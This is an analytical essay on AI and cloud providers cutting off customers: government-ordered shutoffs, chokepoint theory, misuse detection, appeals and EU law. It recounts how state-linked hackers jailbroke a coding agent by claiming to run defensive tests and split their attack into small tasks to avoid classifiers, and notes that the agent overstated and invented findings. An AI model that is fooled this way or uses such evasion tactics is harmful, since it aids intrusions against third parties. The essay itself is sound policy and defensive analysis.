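# Cutting off access to AI and cloud services: safety control and coercion

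## What a cutoff is and who controls it

AI and cloud companies run their services on their own machines, so they can cut off a customer remotely. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend all use of its two most advanced models by foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for every customer, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that no customer could use either model by the next day.

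A cutoff is any act by which a provider ends or suspends a customer's use of a service. A provider is a company that runs an AI model or a cloud service on machines it controls and lets customers use it remotely. Cloud services rent out storage, databases and processing power in data centres the customer doesn't own. Most business customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the provider and get answers back. When they sign up, they accept a usage policy, the provider's contractual list of forbidden uses, which for an AI model typically covers things like malware, weapons and fraud.

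### Kinds of cutoff

Every API request carries a key, a long secret string that identifies the caller. The provider's server checks the key before it passes the request to the model. In an API revocation, the provider cancels the key, which it can do without access to the customer's machines. The customer's software keeps running and sending requests, but each one comes back with an error message.

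Account termination is broader because it closes the customer's whole account, including every key and login. A firm with forty keys can keep working if it loses one, but not if it loses the account. A regional block shuts out a whole country or territory, and the provider infers which customers belong to it from their internet addresses, billing details or ownership. In a model withdrawal, the provider switches off one model for everybody while its other models keep running, as Anthropic's did in June. In a cloud suspension, the provider freezes a customer's rented machines and storage, along with whatever the customer has built on them.

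A provider can target a cutoff only as precisely as its records allow. It knows which account sent a request but generally not the nationality of the person who typed it, which is why an order about foreigners also affected Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy.

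### The layers under a service

In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee describes a customer overseas who is checking a suspicious transaction with a bank's AI assistant when it stops working because the underlying model is no longer available. The bank has done nothing wrong, but it cannot restore the model itself because the assistant depends on several layers of technology, most of which belong to others.

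| Layer | In the bank's case | Who can switch it off | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The bank's logins and keys | The provider that issued them | Minutes |
| Application | The assistant software | The bank, or a vendor that hosts the software for it | Minutes |
| Model | The AI model that writes the answers | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes to hours |
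| Cloud | The rented machines and storage | The cloud company | Minutes |
| Chips | The processors in the data centre | As a rule nobody, after installation; governments and makers can stop new deliveries | Months to years |

Unlike cutoffs at other layers, an export ban on chips leaves installed processors running, so it starts to hurt only as demand grows and hardware ages. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that governments can also act at higher layers by controlling access to cloud computing or sanctioning firms and their customers. It ties the power of a chokepoint (a service that many depend on and few control) not only to market share but also to switching costs, the time a replacement needs to pass its tests, the stocks a customer holds, and the time it takes to build new capacity. Customers of a hosted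 AI model are in a weak position on stocks because the model runs in another company's data centre and they cannot store its future answers, whereas a country that fears a chip embargo can stockpile chips.

A second supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same lower layer as the first. A bank that keeps two models ready gets little protection from a cloud suspension if both run in the same cloud.

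### Hosted services and customer-held copies

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that does arithmetic with them. When a provider hosts the model, the file stays in the data centre. The customer sends text, and the provider's machines compute each reply and send it back. The provider can cut a customer off by no longer processing their requests.

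A customer-held copy is a model or program that runs on the customer's own machines or its contractor's. The provider can end the contract, withhold updates or sue, but it cannot shut the copy down remotely. Some installed software, however, periodically checks its licence with the vendor's server. If the program will not run offline, the vendor can still disable it.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give customers the most control. After release, the developer has no list of who holds the file and cannot recall it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives the example of Ollama and LM Studio, tools that run compressed versions of these models on consumer hardware, outside the cloud, where cloud companies cannot monitor their use.

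This escape is only partial for very large models, though. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users of a model this large will have to rent machines, and although the developer can't cut them off, the company that rents out the machines can.

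The loss of control also reduces safety. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations. A provider that sees this on a hosted model can close the account, which is not possible with a downloaded model.

### Who makes the decision

Many cutoffs are the provider's own decision, made because a customer has broken the usage policy, stopped paying or become a legal risk. The provider needs nobody's approval, and the customer can usually contest the decision only after losing service.

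A legal order takes most of that choice away. The main legal instruments are sanctions, which ban dealings with named people, firms or states, and export controls, which require government permission before a technology reaches foreigners. The June order was an export control, and by Anthropic's account the letter contained no specific details of the security concern behind it. The company could still decide how to carry out the order. It covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

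Officials can put informal pressure on a company without issuing an order. An official lets the company know what the government would like, and the company works out what it might lose by refusing, such as contracts, licences or goodwill. The Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, faces this kind of pressure. US pressure on Europe already keeps those machines out of China. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a *New Yorker* report by Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the Trump administration has "expressed a strong preference" for ASML to stop selling China its older machines as well. Congress is advancing a bill to forbid those sales, so the preference may soon become law.

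When an official privately and informally asks a provider to cut off a customer, the cutoff looks the same to outsiders as one the provider chose for itself. The customer has no government order to appeal.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell had already developed a theory of this kind of power with Abraham Newman in the article *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They were arguing against a common view of globalisation, which they associate with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye among others. In that view, dense economic ties spread power around, everyone depends on everyone else, there are several competing centres, and lopsided relationships even out over time.

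Farrell and Newman thought the reverse was happening. They describe an economic network as a set of nodes, such as banks or servers, connected by ties. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a service is often worth more when more people use it, central systems cost less to run, and the operators of the busiest nodes learn fastest. Over time a few nodes become hubs with far more ties than the rest, and no single user can change that by leaving.

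Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was building its own messaging system. Rival banks in Europe and America worried about depending on it, so a group of them built a shared one. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year, and nearly all major banks depended on it.

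A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Cutoffs belong under the chokepoint effect, but a provider that polices misuse tends to acquire the means to monitor use as well as restrict it. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for one of the two models it withdrew, to study jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

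Having a hub on its territory is not enough for a state. Farrell and Newman set two conditions:

- The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together.
- It must have domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, through which it can give the hub orders. Weak regulators, privacy law or resistance from business can all get in the way.

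The article uses these conditions to explain why the United States and its allies could both read financial messaging traffic and shut others out of the system, while on the internet the United States could only read the traffic. In 2019 it had no institutions that would let it demand that other states be excluded.

Institutions can change quickly, however. In an interview that the economist Paul Krugman (2026) published as *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell recalls that before the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury helped SWIFT fend off FBI requests for its data, because it saw protecting the financial system from American security agencies as part of its job. After the attacks, the Treasury reversed its position. SWIFT also kept a mirror of its data in Virginia, within easy reach of US authorities. Something similar seems to have happened with AI. The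 US government already had jurisdiction over Anthropic, and in June 2026 it found a way to order a cutoff under export control law.

I think Farrell and Newman's theory only partly fits the model layer of AI, if "network" is to keep its meaning. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks use it, but a company that calls a hosted model gains much less from others using it too, and could in principle switch to a competitor tomorrow. Farrell and Newman leave out markets with many suppliers and no network infrastructure. AI customers find it hard to leave mostly because there are few suppliers, in few countries (two states have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figure), and because they have fitted their own software around a particular model. This is closer to the older idea of depending on a seller who has no ready substitute. Cloud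 providers are harder to leave, since a customer may have years of data and programs to move.

Later work has altered the theory. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The actor need not be a state, so the definition can cover a provider acting for itself. Farrell and Newman now put more emphasis on how unstable this power is. Their 2019 article stresses how hard hubs are to dislodge in the short to medium term, whereas in the Krugman interview Farrell says that the more a state uses its chokepoints, the more others will defend themselves or retaliate. Their October 2026 essay with Yeling Tan develops this idea into a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the others and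 all end up less safe.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls European alarm over the June shutoff overblown. He thinks the administration reacted in haste to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that it could coerce allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He also notes that Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chips for China in 2025 because it reasoned that tight restrictions would hand the market to Huawei. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but they don't show that Washington lacks the power to cut off access, and Reiners himself writes that it wants to keep the right to use its dominance when convenient. Whether the June order amounted to coercion is a separate question that depends on more than who controlled access.

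### Why a safety tool is also a lever

Providers need some power to cut off access, because a model deceived about a user's purpose will keep helping until somebody stops it. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it pairs its safeguards with monitoring meant to detect and stop successful attacks. In an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state persuaded its coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

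Cutting off access is a close to ideal way for a provider to stop hackers who are using its AI model. It takes effect within minutes, which matters because the attack runs at machine speed. The company can decide alone, without waiting for a court while the intrusion continues, and the hackers have no copy of the model to fall back on.

A hospital or foreign ministry would have no time to move to another service, because the provider can cut off access within minutes. A government that wants the customer cut off needs to pressure only one company, because that company alone decides. The threat of a cutoff may be enough to change what the customer does, because the customer holds no copy. A rule that slows the provider down or guarantees customers a copy would protect the ministry, but it would also protect the hackers unless someone can tell the two apart before access is cut off.

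## Deciding on a misuse ban and correcting mistakes

A provider's safety team rarely knows at first whether a customer is malicious or legitimate, and has to work out what the customer is doing from requests, payment details and login records. At the large AI companies, software screens the traffic and passes some of it to people, who decide whether the customer has broken the usage policy and how to respond. The harshest response is a ban, meaning an account termination for misuse. The customer may then receive an explanation and may appeal, and the provider may restore the account.

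### How a suspicion starts

Software or a complaint can first raise suspicion of misuse. OpenAI's detection methods include safety classifiers, blocklists, hash-matching and reports from outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal images, chiefly of child abuse. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic builds its classifiers from its Claude models and can run several during one conversation, each checking for one type of violation.

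A single request often doesn't reveal misuse. The hackers behind the September 2025 espionage campaign split their attacks into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and each job looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the activity triggered detection only because it went on for so long. Its pace was another sign of misuse, with Claude carrying out several operations a second at the peak. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sifting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. A provider can see such patterns only if it keeps records across many requests.

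OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes other clues that its investigators used against two groups of ChatGPT accounts. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese but asked for short English comments, which one group wanted in the voice of ordinary Americans complaining about electricity prices. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. One group also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports on how to keep fake social media accounts active. Most of these clues prove little alone, since many Chinese speakers want English text and many companies use VPNs.

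Human reviewers can weigh such clues together, read an account's history and look for an innocent explanation. OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content" but doesn't promise to do so every time, so some measures probably take effect without human review.

### The range of measures

A provider that finds a breach doesn't have to close the account. It has at least eight ways to respond.

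| Measure | What happens | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines one request | An innocent user loses one answer | Users can disguise a purpose or split it into harmless-looking parts |
| Classifier block | A separate system stops a request or an answer | Works even after a user has fooled the model | Stops some legitimate work, especially in security |
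| Routing to a weaker model | A less capable model answers instead | The customer keeps working | Doesn't prevent harm that the weaker model can do as well |
| Rate limit | The provider caps requests per minute or day | Takes away machine speed | Hurts legitimate software that needs the same speed |
| Feature removal | The customer loses one function, such as publishing a custom chatbot | Leaves the rest of the service alone | Useless if the harm doesn't depend on that function |
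| Warning | The provider tells the customer to stop | Corrects people who misread the rules | Alerts people who knew them |
| Suspension | The account stops until a set date or the end of a review | Ends the misuse and is easy to undo | An innocent customer has a full outage while it lasts |
| Ban | The provider closes the account | Ends that account's access for good | Does the most damage when it is wrong |

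Refusals and classifier blocks deal with one request at a time, so they miss a user whose individual requests are harmless. When one of the influence groups asked ChatGPT for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, the model refused. It did not refuse the same accounts' requests for comments on electricity bills, because anyone may write such a comment. The group broke the rules by posing under false identities, which OpenAI could see only by looking at the accounts as a whole.

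Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and Anthropic accepts more of the first error to reduce the second. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the line then reaches only requests in this margin, which offer an attacker little. Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June, had a wider margin than any earlier model, and Anthropic tightened its classifier again after the June order. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive for the user, which is a good reason to combine routing with a classifier that raises many of them.

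A rate limit would have taken away much of the speed the spies gained from AI. But it would also cripple a bank's fraud checks, which send requests at machine speed for good reasons.

Suspension fits cases where the evidence justifies stopping an account but not closing it. A ban makes sense once a customer's intent to misuse the service is clear, because that customer will use any remaining access to look for another way in. OpenAI also considers the severity of the violation, earlier violations and legal requirements. Even a justified ban may only move the misuse elsewhere, since threat actors don't always stick to one AI model (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026).

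### Three cases

After Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, its investigators spent ten days working out how far it reached, closing accounts as they found them. Waiting until they had found every account would have kept the hackers unaware but let them carry on. Meanwhile Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", shared information with industry partners and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins among the roughly thirty targets.

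Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it closed or how long the hackers had been at work before it detected them, so outsiders can't judge how quickly it notices such a campaign. That delay matters because the attack moved fast. In one sequence, Claude worked alone for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a human operator then needed two to ten minutes to approve the next step. The hackers were slowed somewhat by having to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work.

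In a second case, the account belonged to a victim. Anthropic disrupted several operations by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for not publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the attackers stole AI API keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. To the provider, these attacks appeared to come from the key's owner. Revoking the key stops the thief without interrupting the owner's other work, whereas banning the owner punishes the victim of a theft. The provider also needs to tell the owner quickly, since the owner may not know that its systems were breached.

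In the third case, Canadian police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

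OpenAI had a system to catch banned users who come back, but it learned that the suspect had used a second account only after the police released the suspect's name. The company has since loosened its referral criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the June account if the company found it today.

The ban was correct under OpenAI's own rules, but it did nothing about the danger. That is a good argument for deciding separately whether to refer a user to the police. A looser threshold for referral will also send the police more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and how many more depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are.

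### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers then uphold 95 per cent of the correct flags and reject 95 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 0.05% |
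| After the detector | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| After review | 4,275 | 500 | 90% |

When one account in 2,000 is malicious, a detector that flags 90 per cent of malicious accounts and only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones is still wrong about more than two-thirds of the accounts it flags, because innocent accounts are so much more common. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 1,999. A malicious account is 900 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, so a flag raises the odds to 900 to 1,999, or about 0.45 to 1. Reviewers are 19 times as likely to keep a correct flag as a wrong one, so the odds rise to about 8.6 to 1 for the flags they keep.

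A provider that wants more reliable flags should first reduce false alarms. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent of malicious accounts would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 31 to 33 per cent. Halving the false alarm rate instead, to 0.05 per cent of innocent accounts, would increase that share to 47 per cent.

At fifteen minutes a flag, reviewing the 14,495 flags in this example would take one person about two years. Reviewers would also wrongly clear 225 offenders, on top of the 500 that the detector missed. The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes as the detector. A professional security tester sends much the same requests as a criminal hacker, so the innocent accounts that software flags tend to be hard for people to clear too. If reviewers cleared only half of the wrongly flagged accounts, fewer than half of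 the accounts they banned would be malicious.

Large customers are also more likely to set off a false alarm, because they send more requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a million. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged that month, while a hospital group whose software sends 500,000 has a 39 per cent chance. A team that bans accounts at the first flag will sooner or later cut off most of its large customers. The team has to look at how often an account is flagged relative to its traffic, and at whether the flags form a pattern.

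### Checking who the customer is

A provider is also more likely to decide correctly if it knows who holds the account. Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, according to versions of its help page that someone saved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The company says it uses the checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Users may have to pass one when they try to use certain capabilities. A personal blog post, *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), adds that from 8 July the company would ask for a photo ID and a selfie when it suspected abuse or an underage user, and that corporate and API customers were exempt. These details, especially the exemption, need confirming because a personal blog is weak evidence of a company's rules.

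Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did. They would also have made it riskier for the espionage hackers to tell Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. They don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key's rightful owner would pass any check. If the blog describes the exemption correctly, they also don't cover people who use a model through their employer's software. For the same reason, checks on some personal accounts would have solved only part of Anthropic's problem in June, when it couldn't tell foreign users from Americans.

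Honest users who are asked to verify their identity must leave a copy of their passport or driving licence on file at a private company. That seems reasonable for access to a model that can break into networks. It's harder to defend for ordinary questions, particularly when the users are dissidents, whom some of the banned operators were trying to monitor.

### Notice, appeal and restoration

After a ban, OpenAI "may notify" the user of its reasons. The user can write to an appeals address, and OpenAI "may reassess". The company firmly commits only to reversing the measure if the appeal succeeds.

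A user banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form that works only while they are logged in to the banned account. On its support page, Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. After a ban for misuse, users of personal plans can still log in to export or delete their data, which makes the ban considerably less harmful to anyone with work stored in the account.

Some wrongful bans involve no judgement about misuse. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a support representative confirms that a fault deactivated some accounts. Users in the thread also complain that OpenAI rejected their appeals without explanation, but these complaints are hard to check.

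Anthropic publishes the number of mistakes it has acknowledged. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Bans had fallen earlier, from 1.1 million in its first report (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the next.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
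| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The share of banned users who appealed has stayed between 3 and 5 per cent, while the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in the latest period. It is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic made more mistakes, perhaps in one bad batch of bans, or its reviewers became more lenient.

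Anthropic's figures also can't show how many bans were wrong. It reversed 42,000, so at least about that many were. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably much too high, since a scammer with a hundred fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but some innocent people also give up or never find the form. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason or type of customer, so a hospital and a throwaway account count the same. Its grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported country, which may have nothing to do with harm. Its analysis of cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 drew on 832 banned accounts, a tiny fraction of the accounts it closed in that time.

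OpenAI publishes less information. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of government requests for user data (620 without message content, 146 with content and 28 emergencies in the first half of 2026) and of child-safety reports (126,597), but not of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI files separate figures for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they count warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several measures, so readers can't tell from them how many Europeans lost access. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the act in 2025 to remove illegal content or hand over information, and the measures it reports there were its own decisions.

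Tumblr granted 42 per cent of its European users' appeals in the second half of 2025, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, but this rate is hard to compare with those for AI and cloud bans. Many of the Tumblr appeals concerned a single removed post, which a second reader can reassess in a minute. It is harder to reassess a ban based on months of suspicious activity. Tumblr's higher rate may also mean that it makes more mistakes or admits them more readily.

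### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties of notice and appeal for online services. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict a user, including by closing an account, because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must set out the facts, the rule applied and the ways to contest the decision. It must arrive no later than the restriction, but the provider doesn't have to give advance warning.

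Article 20 gives users a free electronic complaints procedure for at least six months after the decision. In the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary manner and may not leave the outcome to automated systems alone. But Article 20 binds only online platforms, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines as hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, other than as a minor side feature.

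These definitions fit AI services badly. OpenAI's catalogue of custom chatbots and its developer forum look like online platforms because they make users' material public, but a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't. ChatGPT is arguably a hosting service subject to Article 17, since it stores conversations and uploaded files, and OpenAI includes it in its DSA report. Anthropic includes only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and doesn't list them, though the measures it describes concern links in web search. A ban based on where the user lives seems to fall outside Article 17 in any case, because it doesn't depend on anything the user wrote.

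On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, as a search engine, in the Digital Services Act's strictest class, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They also point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users are only part of its audience, and that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately.

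The new duties don't include a right to appeal a ban, because Articles 17 and 20 apply to hosting services and platforms. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a very large online platform, which brings content moderation duties. But Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that platform law also shields companies from liability for what their users upload, and a chatbot's answers aren't uploads. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI has to assess risks from systems related to its search service, which might include the chat function. The assessment could then cover wrongful bans as a risk to fundamental rights, but this wouldn't give individual users a remedy.

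Social media users can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, a list that includes no AI service (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

Business customers who call a model through an API probably have the weakest position. They don't publish anything on the provider's service, so Article 20 doesn't cover them, and it is doubtful that Article 17 does. A 2019 EU regulation requires marketplaces and app stores to give sellers a statement of reasons when suspending them and, with exceptions, thirty days' notice before ending the service altogether. A hospital that buys access to a model isn't selling anything through the provider, so its protections depend on its contract.

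### Cutting off without warning

Attackers can finish before a normal notice period ends. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the thieves used a single stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so the attack would have been over before a day's notice expired. Some offenders would also use a warning to prepare. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking spies, active against more than twenty organisations, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The influence operators whom OpenAI banned made plans for backup accounts.

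Whether a provider should give notice before a cutoff depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that an account is malicious, *H* the harm its owner would do during a delay, and *C* the harm that an immediate cutoff would do to an innocent customer. Cutting off at once is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. In the example with 10 million accounts, *p* is 0.31 for an account that has only been flagged, so an immediate cutoff is better only if *H* is more than about 2.2 times *C*. After review, *p* is about 0.9, and *H* only has to be more than about a ninth of *C*.

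For most personal accounts *C* is small, because an innocent user loses a chatbot for some days. Immediate action is therefore easy to justify when the suspicion is hacking. For a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent referrals, or a ministry in the middle of a crisis, *C* may exceed any harm a hijacked account could do in half an hour. That is enough time for a reviewer to read the logs and phone the customer, and it is a small part of the three hours that the thieves needed. So a provider should review such a customer's case before cutting off access, even if it cuts off unknown accounts first and reviews them later.

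A provider can often stop misuse without cutting off the whole customer. If a hospital's account is used to attack other networks, the cause is more likely a stolen key or a single employee than the hospital itself. The provider can cancel the key involved at once and leave the others running. This fails when the hospital runs everything on one key, or when it reaches the model through a software vendor whose account serves hundreds of clients.

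A blanket exemption for hospitals and ministries would be a mistake, though, because it would make their keys the most valuable ones to steal. Public bodies can also be behind the misuse. OpenAI thinks one of the influence groups worked for a company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, and Anthropic describes the Russian-speaking spies' methods as consistent with state espionage.

The harm of a wrongful ban grows with every hour it lasts, so halving the time it takes to restore access does about as much good as halving the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic's published figures don't include how long its 42,000 reversals took. A hospital with its own contact at the provider might regain access within an hour or two. A hospital that uses the model through a vendor has no account of its own, so it can't log in to reach the appeal form.

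## Checking whether bans reduce misuse

When a provider bans a hacker, it knows that the account has stopped but not whether the hacker has. The hacker may open another account, buy access from a reseller, switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model. Such moves are called displacement, a term from criminology. Because of displacement, nobody can tell from the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic closed in the first half of 2026 how much harm it prevented.

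### Measuring the effect of a ban

The effect of a ban equals the help the banned service gave beyond the next best tool, multiplied by the time the user needs to replace the service. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic tries to estimate a similar quantity called uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it. Uplift overstates the effect of a ban because few banned attackers go back to working without AI.

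Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group breaks into 20 companies a month with the help of a hosted model. With the best open-weight model it can run, it would manage 14. If the group gets back into the hosted service after half a month, the ban has prevented (20 − 14) × 0.5 = 3 break-ins. The result changes a lot with the quality of the open-weight model and the length of the lockout:

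| Break-ins a month with the open-weight model | Prevented if the group returns after half a month | Prevented if it returns after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 36 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 6 |

This assumes that the group can use the open-weight model from the first day. If it needed a quarter of a month to set the model up, and managed only 8 break-ins a month without AI, the ban would prevent another 1.5 break-ins. The calculation also leaves out people who never try because they expect a ban, and amateurs who give up after their first ban. Bans may well work best on these two groups, which are also the hardest to count.

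Determined users keep getting new accounts after each ban. If a provider takes ten days to detect each account and a group of these users needs one day to get another, the group has access to the hosted model for ten days in every eleven. Detecting accounts in five days would reduce that only to five days in six. If each new account instead took ten days to get, the group would have access half the time. So a provider with persistent offenders may gain more from stricter checks at sign-up than from faster detection.

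The same calculation applies to an honest customer who loses a service, and the loss is often larger. A hospital has to choose another model, sign a contract, adapt its software and test the result before doctors can rely on it. This may take months, and the hospital won't buy a stolen key in the meantime. Cutoffs therefore tend to last longest for customers who obey the rules, and so are less effective against criminals than against a ministry or court that a government wants to pressure.

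### Where banned users go

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

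Resold accounts and open-weight models both weaken bans, but a provider can still detect and close a resold account, which it can't do with an open-weight model. The NCSC doesn't report what proportion of attackers use each route, or how many ever had a hosted account to lose. Some of the rise may come from people who started with open models because they were cheap.

The agency's description of the attacks suggests that a better model would have added little. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them "no new capability" compared with what a typical attacker could already get. The tools did make the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The activity is also easy to detect for now, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier. If a ban pushes an attacker from a discreet hosted model to software that is easier to detect, defenders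 benefit even though the attacks continue.

Better evidence of displacement comes from companies that copy AI models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Closing a single account barely reduces the capacity of a network that size, so a provider has to find the whole network to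 have much effect.

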